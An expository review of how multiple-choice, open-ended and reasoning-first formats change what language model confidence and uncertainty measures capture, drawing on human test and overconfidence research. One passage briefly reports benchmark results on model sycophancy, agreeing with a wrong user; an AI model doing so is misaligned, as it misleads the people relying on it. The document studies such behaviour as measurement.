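# How Question Format Changes What Measures of Language Model Uncertainty Capture

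## What uncertainty measures read and what a question format changes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so researchers look for a number that tracks how likely an answer is to be correct. Candidate measures use the token probabilities, the model's answers when it is given the same question many times, its stated confidence, or its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes to produce each token.

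Benchmarks often use multiple choice because a program can grade the chosen letter. Users mostly ask open questions, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A result about uncertainty in one format may not hold in another. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty measures on five models and found that how well a measure worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first.

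### One question in three formats

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, and Sydney is the common mistake.

A multiple-choice version adds four lettered options, such as A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, C. Canberra, D. Perth, and the model replies with one letter. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) builds such items from a set of science questions by shuffling the correct answer among three wrong options, or distractors. The measures now depend on the model's probabilities at one position in the text, where the letter goes. If the model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.25, 0.05, 0.65 and 0.05, token confidence in C is 0.65. The entropy of the four probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is 1.34 bits, on a range from 0 (everything on one letter) to 2 (all four equal). Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that pick C. Because the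 answer is a single token, sampling agreement adds no new information as long as the sampling follows the model's own probabilities, since a hundred draws will give C about 65 times.

Without the options, the model writes its own answer: "Canberra", or "The capital is Canberra", or "Canberra, in the ACT". Each string $y$ has its own probability given the question $x$, the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

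$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Longer answers multiply more token probabilities below one, so they score lower for their length alone. The usual correction is to take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 as a product and 0.9 after the root. Neither figure is the probability that the model answers Canberra, because the model spreads that probability over every way of phrasing the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also point out that when many answers are valid, there is no single target sequence whose probability can be measured. Sampling agreement avoids this problem but requires a judge to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. Entropy requires the same judge, and the version called semantic entropy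 groups answers by meaning before computing their spread.

With reasoning first, the model might write that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, a city founded as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, and only then give its answer. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, split outputs of this kind (theirs were solutions to mathematics problems) into reasoning tokens and answer tokens, and computed token confidence either from the answer alone or from the whole sequence. The answer-only reading depends on the reasoning already written. Once the text places parliament in Canberra, "Canberra" at the end is close to certain, and a chain that had gone wrong early would have made "Sydney" close to certain in just the same way. Sampling agreement averages over chains $r$ instead:

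$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

If seven of ten reasoning chains end at Canberra and three at Sydney, each with a final token probability of 0.99, token confidence is 0.99 for every chain, but sampling agreement is only about 0.7. In multiple choice without reasoning, the two measures were the same.

When a prompt asks for stated confidence as a percentage, the model's answer, such as "73%", is more generated text. The request is the same in every question format, but the percentage follows a list of options in multiple-choice questions, the model's own phrase in short-answer questions, and a whole argument in long-form questions. If the model hedges in words, someone also has to convert the words into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 such expressions and found that models often use "possible"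 with much less uncertainty than people attach to it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. They choose which tokens' activations it reads. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, and trains the probe to predict whether ten sampled answers will disagree. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast news events. In one experiment, its probe reads the prompt and the reasoning up to the final answer, and is trained to predict whether that answer is correct. A multiple-choice prompt normally lists the options before its last token, so a probe at that token can use information about them, whereas an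 open-ended prompt gives it only the question.

### Confidence and uncertainty

Confidence describes a particular answer to a question, while uncertainty describes the question alone, although people use the words as opposites. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes confidence as $C(x, s)$ and uncertainty as $U(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $s$ is the answer. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, one model might put 0.6 on Canberra and 0.4 on Sydney, while another puts 0.6 on Canberra and splits the rest evenly among three other cities. Both have the same confidence in Canberra, but their uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.97 bits for the first and 1.60 bits for the second.

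The gap widens when a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compares questions with different numbers of correct answers. As the number rose, Llama-3.1-70B became more accurate, but most methods of estimating confidence gave lower scores. The model was spreading its probability over several correct answers, and the measures counted that spread as uncertainty. A multiple-choice question with only one correct option avoids this problem.

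In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had five models state separately their uncertainty about the question and their confidence in the answer. Stated uncertainty matched the error rate better on open-ended questions, while stated confidence did better on multiple-choice ones. The researchers suggest that a short list lets a model eliminate options and so judge one choice precisely even when it finds the whole question hard. That is plausible, but their open-ended and multiple-choice questions came from different datasets, so subject matter and difficulty changed along with the format.

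### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. To check this, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. The expected calibration error is the weighted average gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

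Discrimination is a matter of order only. Draw one correct answer $x^+$ and one wrong answer $x^-$ at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher score $\hat{s}$. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is how often, Sarfati and colleagues explain, you would win that bet:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\bigr)$$

Ties count as half a win, so a score that carries no information gets 0.5.

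Here are five invented answers, three of them correct, with three different scores attached. The ECE uses two bins, below and above 0.5.

| Answer | Graded | Original score | Divided by ten | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 2 | correct | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 4 | correct | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| **ECE** | | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0 |
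| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

For the original score, the upper bin contains answers 1 to 3, with mean confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.67. The lower bin contains answers 4 and 5, with mean confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0.5. The weighted gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.08 each, which add up to 0.16. For AUROC, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher score in five of them. The exception is the pair of answers 3 and 4, where answer 3 is wrong but scores higher.

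Dividing every score by ten leaves the order alone, so AUROC does not move, while the ECE more than triples. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) states the general rule: any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves its AUROC unchanged. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) takes this to the limit with a score that never exceeds 0.001 and still separates right from wrong perfectly. The constant column fails the other way round. It has no calibration error at all and is useless for choosing which answers to check. (The ECE itself is also less solid than it looks. With ten bins instead of two, the original score's ECE goes from 0.16 to 0.36.)

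Real models can produce scores close to the constant column. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the bins departs from overall accuracy. The models were right on 28% of these questions, and after a calibration step the stated scores mostly stayed near that figure. Comparing two formats by ECE alone can therefore miss a large difference in how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

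### The formats score different events

Both statistics need a verdict on each answer, and the format decides what the verdict is about. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, write $\mathcal{A}_Q$ for the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$. An open-ended response $R$ is right if it falls anywhere in that set. A multiple-choice response is right only if it equals the one listed correct answer $a$, and the model receives $a$ in its input, next to the wrong options $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The task changes from generating a correct answer to separating one from its neighbours. Extending their notation to an answer $R_r$ that follows a chain of reasoning $r$, a calibrated confidence estimates one of three probabilities:

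- multiple choice: $P(\hat{R} = a \mid Q, a, w_1, \dots, w_n)$, picking the correct option;
- open-ended: $P(R \in \mathcal{A}_Q \mid Q)$, producing a correct answer;
- reasoning first, open-ended: $P(R_r \in \mathcal{A}_Q \mid Q, r)$, ending this chain at a correct answer.

A model's confidence in its answer to the same question can differ between formats and still be calibrated in each. Suppose a model knows the answer with probability $k$ and otherwise guesses evenly among four options when they are given. It succeeds with probability $k$ on the open question and $k + (1-k)/4$ on the multiple-choice one. If $k = 0.6$, the calibrated confidences are 0.6 and 0.7. If $k = 0$, they are 0 and 0.25.

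Real models gain more from the list than this. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same questions in several languages, with and without candidate answers in the prompt. Accuracy was 46.9% without candidates and 75.8% when the prompt showed the correct answer among three distractors. Guessing blindly on the questions it missed without candidates would have raised accuracy to only about 60%. Showing the distractors alone lowered accuracy to 42.2%, so the list did not help merely by showing what an answer should look like.

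Which format produces higher scores depends on the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that multiple-choice accuracy was 9.2 points higher than open-ended accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, the five models did 2.9 to 32.9 points better in the open-ended format. Because the gap varies in direction and size, no fixed correction can convert one format's success rate into the other's.

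For open-ended questions, whether an answer counts as correct also depends on the grader. When Wen and colleagues asked when the Azores were discovered, a compressed copy of the model wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Around 1427". A more lenient grader could have accepted it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, switching to exact matching lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387 across 15 combinations of model and dataset. With no change in the model, a confidence score that averaged 0.49 would be about right under the looser rule but about ten percentage points too high under the stricter one.

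### Scale, noise and construct

Psychologists have long used scores to measure properties they can't observe directly, such as extraversion or mathematical ability. Such a property is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. For an uncertainty measure, the intended construct is something like how well the model's knowledge supports its answer. A score can be calibrated without reflecting this. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines seven small models, six of which stated a confidence of 95% or more on over 87% of trials. If such a model happened to be right 95% of the time, its scores would be nearly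 calibrated but would give almost no information about which answers were right. The paper calls this a failure of validity rather than calibration.

So when confidence on the same questions differs between two formats, there are three things the format may have changed.

The format may have changed the scale. In the guessing model above, it changes only the scale, because $k + (1-k)/4$ rises steadily with $k$ and both formats therefore rank the questions in the same order. The means differ and the ECE may too, but a researcher who knows the formula can convert one score into the other without losing information.

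Changing the question format may change the noise, the part of a score that varies between readings for reasons unrelated to the question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had a model write 16 separate analyses of the same question, solution and final answer, each ending in a confidence score. The scores varied, and they varied more when the solution could change too. A format in which the model first writes a long chain of reasoning creates more opportunities for such variation. Noise weakens the correlation between two formats even if both measure exactly the same property. If repeated readings within each format correlate at 0.5, then the two formats should correlate at only about 0.5. Averaging repeated readings reduces the noise and raises the correlation.

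Or the format may have changed what is being measured. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on answer options alone, without the questions. It found the correct option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU where chance is 10%, and 83% of the time on a revised TruthfulQA, a two-option test of common misconceptions. A model that relied on such cues would be confident more because the wrong options looked odd than because it knew the subject. The researchers add that a model that also sees the question may not use these cues, so their result shows only that the cues exist. If a model does use them, rescaling or averaging its multiple-choice confidence will not make it a measure of what the model could have answered without the options.

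Ghosh and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.086 between raw stated confidence and their other two signals, sampling agreement and the probe. Rank correlation does not change under any single increasing change of scale, so a difference of that kind cannot explain such a low figure. Noise could explain it, or a difference in what the signals reflect. Telling these two apart requires repeated readings of each signal on the same questions, as it does for a low correlation between two formats.

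## How item format changes test scores and confidence in people

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models existed. A student who scores 80% on a multiple-choice test and 65% on an open-ended version may have used the same ability both times, or two partly different ones. Psychologists who study confidence face a similar problem, because the same people look well calibrated in one format and badly overconfident in another.

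### The same test items in different formats

Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, took two sets of mathematical reasoning items and two sets of verbal comprehension items and wrote each set in three formats: open-ended, standard multiple choice, and Coombs multiple choice, in which students cross out the options they think are wrong. They gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders. Their hypothesis was that format changes only the scale and the noise. If $T$ is a student's ability, the score in format $f$ is then

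$$X_f = a_f + b_f\,T + e_f$$

where $a_f$ and $b_f$ set the scale and $e_f$ is random error. All three may differ between formats, but $T$ has no subscript, because the ability is the same in each. Equivalence in this sense allows one format to be far harder than another.

In verbal comprehension, the hypothesis that the formats measure the same thing failed when the open-ended test was compared with standard multiple choice and with Coombs multiple choice. It held between the two multiple-choice formats, and among all three formats in mathematics. Reading items may differ from mathematics items because their options are also text about the passage. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, note that the questions and options in reading tests sometimes supply context that helps a child find the right option.

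Traub and Fisher could not identify the extra ingredient. They had also tested the students' recall and recognition memory, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions. A factor analysis, a method for explaining the correlations among tests by a few underlying abilities, found the expected mathematical and verbal factors and three minor ones. Only one of the minor factors resembled a format factor, and only weakly, and the additional tests did not correlate with the minor factors as the researchers had expected.

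Much of the newer evidence comes from medical schools, where examiners worry that patients do not arrive with a list of possible diagnoses. The usual exam item there is the single-best-answer question, which is multiple choice with one correct option. The alternative is an open-ended question answered in a word or short phrase. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) pooled scores from six groups of students, 1,191 people in total. Short-answer scores were 0.52 standard deviations lower on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher, so the gap was not statistically significant. Most of the disagreement came from one group, whose students scored 1.05 standard deviations higher on short answers, which the investigators had marked by hand. Without that group, short-answer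 scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.01. The remaining five groups agreed closely, but they came from only two studies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

The same meta-analysis pooled two measures of test quality for short-answer questions. Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. Item discrimination is how strongly success on one item correlates with the score on the whole test, and is unrelated to the AUROC of a confidence score. Sher and colleagues report 1.45 for item discrimination and 0.43 for reliability, both as Fisher's z, a transformation that makes correlations easier to average. These convert back to about 0.90 and 0.41. An item discrimination of 0.90 is implausibly high and a reliability of 0.41 is poor, so the two labels may be swapped. Three individual studies compared matched multiple-choice and short-answer tests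 and found reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.88, about 0.85 and 0.91, and 0.69 and 0.73, with multiple choice first in each pair.

Those three figures come from the literature review in Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, which also reports the cleanest experiment on the subject. The researchers made short-answer versions of 100 multiple-choice items from the United States medical licensing examination by removing the options and changing the wording only where necessary. For example, "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" became "what is the most likely diagnosis". For a year, every student who sat a national internal medicine exam answered four randomly chosen items, two in each format, and nobody saw the same item twice. The exam usually counted towards grades, so the students had a reason to try.

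A panel of physicians discarded 29 items as too ambiguous without their answer options. On the other 71, students were right 80% of the time with options and 65% of the time without. Mean item discrimination, the correlation between an item and the whole-test score, was 0.18 with options and 0.19 without. The whole-test score came entirely from multiple-choice items, so if multiple choice drew on some skill of its own, items in that format should have correlated better with that score than short-answer items did.

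An item best separates strong from weak performers when about half the students get it right, and 65% is closer to half than 80% is. Mee and colleagues found in simulations that the added difficulty alone could explain the slightly higher discrimination of short answers. That advantage could therefore be hiding a small skill specific to multiple choice.

School surveys show a similar result in much larger samples. PIRLS, an international survey of reading, and TIMSS, which covers mathematics and science, both mix multiple-choice and open-ended items. Schult and Sparfeldt regrouped the fourth-grade reading items from 2006 and mathematics items from 2007 into a separate scale for each format. They then compared how strongly each scale correlated with German children's school grades, using about 7,600 children for reading and 5,100 for mathematics. Every correlation was around 0.5, and the formats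 differed by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. Multiple-choice items were more precise for children near the average, and open-ended items were more precise for the very weak and the very strong.

This is a lenient test of equivalence because the surveys' designers often drop items that do not fit a single scale, which removes some format effects before anyone can look for them. The two formats could also measure different abilities that each correlate 0.5 with school grades. The direct correlation between the formats was above 0.60, before any correction for unreliability. Schult and Sparfeldt cite a 2003 review by Rodriguez in which that correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same question text. In other studies, which modelled a separate factor for each format, the correlations between factors ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 or more.

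### Guessing, cueing and recognition

Blind guessing explains little of the advantage that options give. Students who guess at random should choose each option equally often, including the least popular wrong one. In the experiment by Mee and colleagues, only 1% of students on average chose that option, so only about 1% should have reached the correct option by random guessing. The advantage was 15 percentage points.

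Most of the gap comes from cueing, where the options supply information that the question does not. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) gave 266 medical students 15 clinical questions, first with a box to type in and later with a list of options. On a question about a blood film from a patient with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, 141 students typed the right answer, and 113 of the remaining 125 then picked it from the list. On another, about a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, 42 students typed the right answer, a test for ketones, and another 165 chose it from the list. With five options per question, blind guessing would have added about 25 correct answers on the first question and 45 on the second.

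The students were seeing each question for the second time, so some of the gain may come from extra time to think. Mee and colleagues describe a later study by the same group that varied the order of the two formats. The gap shrank substantially when students saw the options first, presumably because they remembered them when typing their answers.

A student who cannot produce "ketones" from memory may still recognise it as the right answer in a list of options. Psychologists distinguish recall, retrieving an answer from the question alone, from recognition, judging an answer that is provided. Options also help a student who recognises nothing but can rule out three of the five, and they indicate what kind of answer the examiner wants. One item in the experiment by Mee and colleagues asked about the next diagnostic step, and the correct answer was that no further testing was needed. Students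 who saw this option at least considered it, but many who answered without options had no reason to suppose that "nothing" was acceptable.

Students spent 105 seconds on a short-answer item and 83 on its multiple-choice version, which fits the idea that recall is more work. Typing alone doesn't explain the extra 22 seconds, because answers were limited to 60 characters and a medical student can type that many in less time.

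Answer options can also make an item harder. Thirteen of the 71 items were easier without them, a pattern testers call negative cueing. The usual explanation is that one wrong option is very tempting, but Mee and colleagues looked for this and found no clear sign of it.

### Why a harder format can measure the same thing

Testers often write the chance that a student answers an item correctly as

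$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Suppose that removing the options adds 0.77 to $b$ for everyone. A student who was right 80% of the time is now right 65% of the time, which is the average drop in the experiment by Mee and colleagues. A stronger student falls from 95% to 90% and a weaker one from 50% to 32%. All three scores drop, by different amounts, and nobody overtakes anybody. Raising the bar in a high jump has the same effect: fewer people clear it, but it still measures how high they can jump.

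Mee and colleagues think it more reasonable to say that the two formats measure very similar constructs on somewhat different scales than to call multiple choice defective. They base this on their own data and on earlier studies in which scores in the two formats correlated highly. Sam and colleagues disagree and argue that short answers test a future doctor's ability, while multiple choice tests the ability to pass exams. Their data show that the lists of answer options made the questions easier, but not that different students would score highest, which a change of construct would require.

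Students' rankings would change between formats if options helped some students more than others with the same knowledge. A student who is good at eliminating wrong options would rank higher on the multiple-choice test than on the open-ended one. The benefit can also differ between groups, such as girls and boys. In terms of the earlier equation, the multiple-choice score would contain a second ability as well as $T$.

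Two formats could rank students identically and still disagree about which questions are hard. Across the 71 items, the percentage correct with options correlated only 0.64 with the percentage correct without them. With about 176 students per short-answer item, the sampling error in each percentage is three or four points, probably too little to explain much of the disagreement. So the list of options made some questions much easier, others slightly easier and a few harder. These differences largely average out in an exam score, which adds up many items. A language model's confidence is meant to show which of that model's answers to trust, so differences between individual questions matter and do not average out.

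### Two-choice questions and ranges

In the standard experiment on human confidence, a person reads a general-knowledge question with two possible answers, picks one, and states a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. Researchers subtract the proportion of correct answers from mean confidence, and a positive difference indicates overconfidence. Unlike the expected calibration error, this difference can be positive or negative, so overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

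In another common task, people answer a numerical question with a range. For example, they might give a low and a high figure for the length of the Nile, chosen so that they are 90% sure the true length lies between them. If they are calibrated, nine out of ten such ranges will contain the answer.

Moore and Healy report that people's 90% ranges, which should contain the answer 90% of the time, contain it less than half the time. They call this form of overconfidence overprecision. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reports that even ranges people are 100% sure of often contain the answer only about 40% of the time. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) describes three experiments that used methods designed to remove statistical artefacts. They found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions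 but pronounced overconfidence in ranges.

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson documented this effect, called format dependence, in the same year. Hansson and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three formats for expressing the same beliefs. Overconfidence was close to zero when people chose between two answers, slight when they rated a single statement from 0% to 100%, and extreme when they produced ranges.

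Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that the ranges were in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be. The two sets of numbers are consistent, because if a person's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range cut to 40% of its proper width will contain the answer about 49% of the time.

*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 study in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges at a given confidence level, such as 90%, and then asked the same people how often those ranges would contain the answer. Their estimates were much lower, around 50%. A single fixed degree of belief seems unlikely to produce both numbers.

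### Random error

Random error in reporting could explain why people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, without any bias in how they think. Suppose a person's sense of certainty is perfectly calibrated, but they report it with a random error of 10 percentage points up or down. In the middle of the scale, the errors cancel. At the bottom of a two-choice scale they can't, because the lowest allowed answer is 50%. Someone who is purely guessing will report 50% or 60%, an average of 55%, but will be right only half the time. At the top, someone who is certain and right will report 90% or 100%, an average of 95%. Overconfidence will therefore change to underconfidence somewhere near 75% correct.

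Researchers had observed this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, for decades, and many took it as evidence of biased thinking. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of it comes from how overconfidence is measured. Besides the ends of the scale, the problem is that the overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so when chance raises measured accuracy, it lowers the score by the same amount, and vice versa. For example, if four groups all have true confidence and true accuracy of 75%, but by chance two measure 80% accurate and two measure 70%, the first two will look "easy" and underconfident by five points, and the other two "hard" and overconfident by five. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems across many studies, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared.

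The choice of questions may also make people look overconfident. Someone who doesn't know a country's capital can reasonably guess its most famous city and will usually be right, though not for Australia. A quiz with many such exceptions will make sensible people look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues found that hand-picked questions produced more overconfidence than representative samples, and that difficulty didn't fully explain the difference.

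Removing the options makes questions harder and also removes the 50% floor. Either change could affect overconfidence, even if people judge what they know in the same way.

Random error in the width of people's ranges can also make them look overconfident, because a range that is too narrow loses more correct answers than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. If half of a person's 90% ranges are 0.5 times the width they should be and the rest are 1.5 times that width, the two groups contain the correct answer about 59% and 99% of the time, for an average of 79%. Soll and Klayman tested for this and concluded that variable width was a secondary cause, and that the main cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow.

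### Small samples from memory

Hansson and colleagues offer a reason for the narrowness. When asked for the population of Burma, someone who doesn't know it thinks of a few similar countries whose populations they know, and treats those as representative of all such countries. Hansson and colleagues call this naive sampling, and it does little harm in one question format but a lot in another.

Suppose the person thinks of four Asian countries, and someone asks for the probability that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people. If one of the four has a population in that range, the person answers 25%. The estimate is rough, but a proportion in a random sample is right on average, so the errors largely cancel over many questions.

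Now suppose the person must supply a range that is certain to contain the answer, and gives the smallest and largest populations that came to mind. Burma and the $n$ remembered countries make $n + 1$ countries, and if they are a random selection, any of them is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. Burma falls outside the range exactly when it is one of those two, so

$$P(\text{range contains the answer}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1}$$

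A "100%" range based on three remembered countries contains the true value half the time, as Hansson and colleagues found in a simulation with real population data. With seven countries, it does so three-quarters of the time. A 50% range based on four examples also falls short, containing the true value only 34% of the time, partly because a small sample tends to be less spread out than the population and partly because its centre differs from the population's. People's 100% ranges often contain the true value only 40% of the time. The formula gives a rate that low only with fewer than three examples, so either people remember very few or something else also narrows their ranges.

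The account predicts that people will be much less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce it. Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Twenty of them produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries at 50%, 75% and 100% confidence. Each of the other twenty received one producer's ranges and estimated the probability that each range contained the true population. The judges were significantly less overconfident than the producers. When the judges then produced ranges for the same countries, their overconfidence went back up, so differences between the people or the countries don't explain the result.

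The judges were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points, although the simulation predicted almost no overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest that producers and judges tend to think of the same countries. If they thought of exactly the same ones, the format effect would disappear, because a range based on four remembered countries will seem wide enough to anyone who remembers the same four. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two further experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the ranges instead of producing them.

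Later work supports the idea that people draw small samples from memory when asked for an estimate. In four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), people sometimes guessed values that they had rated as the least likely. This is easier to explain if they report whatever value comes to mind than if they consult the whole distribution. A model in which short-term memory limits the sample fitted the data best.

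In Haran's dissertation on overprecision, people give a probability for each of a set of intervals covering all possible values, instead of setting a range themselves. This method reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it. Naive sampling predicts a reduction, since people are judging ranges that someone else has set. But the method also forces them to consider values far from their best guess, which would help if overprecision came from too narrow a focus.

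### Fixation on one option

*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) proposes that people are overconfident on two-choice questions because they focus narrowly on one option. In the authors' model, one option feels more familiar almost at once. The person then searches memory for reasons it might be true, builds an explanation from them, and becomes confident because the explanation sounds good. They barely consider the other option, even though an explanation for it might have sounded nearly as good.

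If so, making people judge each option separately should lower their confidence. Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students 30 questions about personal finance. In the usual procedure, students chose an answer and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In the separate procedure, they saw one option at a time and gave the probability that it was true, as in a true/false test. The two numbers did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them:

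$$\text{confidence in } A = \frac{C(A)}{C(A) + C(B)}$$

A student who gave 80% to one option and 40% to the other thus ended with a confidence of 67% in the first. (Some students in each procedure gave probabilities without first making an explicit choice.)

Separate judgment lowered both confidence and overconfidence, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also made confidence more responsive to how tempting the distractor was. Each question had either a tempting or a weak distractor, based on how many high-school students had chosen it in an earlier survey. For example, one question asked which insurance covers damage to your own car after an accident you caused. The answer is collision. The tempting distractor was "liability", which 35% of the high-school students had chosen, and the weak one was "comprehensive", which about 10% had chosen. Among students who chose an answer first, replacing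 a tempting distractor with a weak one raised accuracy by a standardised effect of 0.68 in the usual procedure and 0.66 in the separate one. The effect on confidence was only 0.15 in the usual procedure, compared with 0.67 in the separate one.

The rescaling allows another explanation. People may rate almost any single statement as fairly likely, and two high ratings will always pull the rescaled confidence towards 50%. But a general tendency to give high ratings would not make confidence more sensitive to the distractor, so the first experiment counts against this explanation. The second experiment, with 141 students, gives less clear evidence. Some students had to write down why each option might be true before rating it. Their overconfidence fell further, in places into underconfidence, and the distractor's effect on their confidence was 0.40, compared with 0.03 in the usual procedure.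 But this time sensitivity did not differ significantly between procedures.

Error models can accommodate these results after the fact by assuming that separate judgment changes the amount of error, but as Sieck and colleagues observe, the models did not predict that it would. Trick questions cannot explain the drop in overconfidence, because all the groups answered the same questions with distractors chosen in the same way. They may explain why overconfidence was so high to begin with, since the researchers picked distractors that were likely to mislead, which is the kind of selection Juslin and colleagues warn about. On a representative set of two-choice questions, there may be little overconfidence for fixation to explain.

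## How listed answer options change a model's confidence

Answer options help human examinees mostly by cueing, which testers have to infer from the scores. With a language model, a researcher can trace how the listed options affect the confidence score, from the prompt to the final calculation. The final calculation alone can change the model's measured confidence.

### From the list to a score

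The model processes the whole prompt before it answers, so every listed option can affect the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, such as "The", so the researcher divides each letter's probability by the sum for all four. *I-CALM* (2026), which compares stated confidence with token confidence, uses the chosen letter's probability without this division. The two methods give nearly the same value when the four letters have almost all the probability.

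To see what the division does, suppose the model treats the list purely as a restriction. It takes the probability it would have given each answer in free text and shares it out again over the options. If $L$ is the list and $x$ the question, confidence in answer $a$ is

$$C(a \mid x, L) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{o \in L} P(o \mid x)}$$

Suppose the right answer has a free-text probability of 0.20 and the three distractors have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The other 0.70 belongs to answers that are not on the list. The four options add up to 0.30, so confidence in the right answer is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. If the test-writer replaces the 0.05 distractor with one that has a free-text probability of 0.18, the sum rises to 0.43 and confidence falls to 0.20/0.43, or 0.47.

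| Option | Free-text probability | List with weak distractor | List with strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Weak distractor | 0.05 | 0.17 | not listed |
| Strong rival | 0.18 | not listed | 0.42 |
| Third distractor | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fourth distractor | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The model's belief in the right answer stays at 0.20 throughout. After the swap, entropy over the four options rises only from 1.41 to 1.51 bits, while confidence drops by 20 points. If 0.30 of the 0.70 assigned to unlisted answers is on a single wrong answer, the model will tend to give that answer to the open question but still pick the right one from the first list.

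Neither 0.67 nor 0.47 is a mistake. Anyone who learns that one of four answers is correct should drop all the others and rescale. But the rescaling is only right if the list gives no further hint. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid x, L) \propto P(a \mid x)\; P(L \mid a, x)$$

where the second factor is how likely the test-writer was to produce this particular list if $a$ were the answer. Plain division assumes that this factor is the same for every option.

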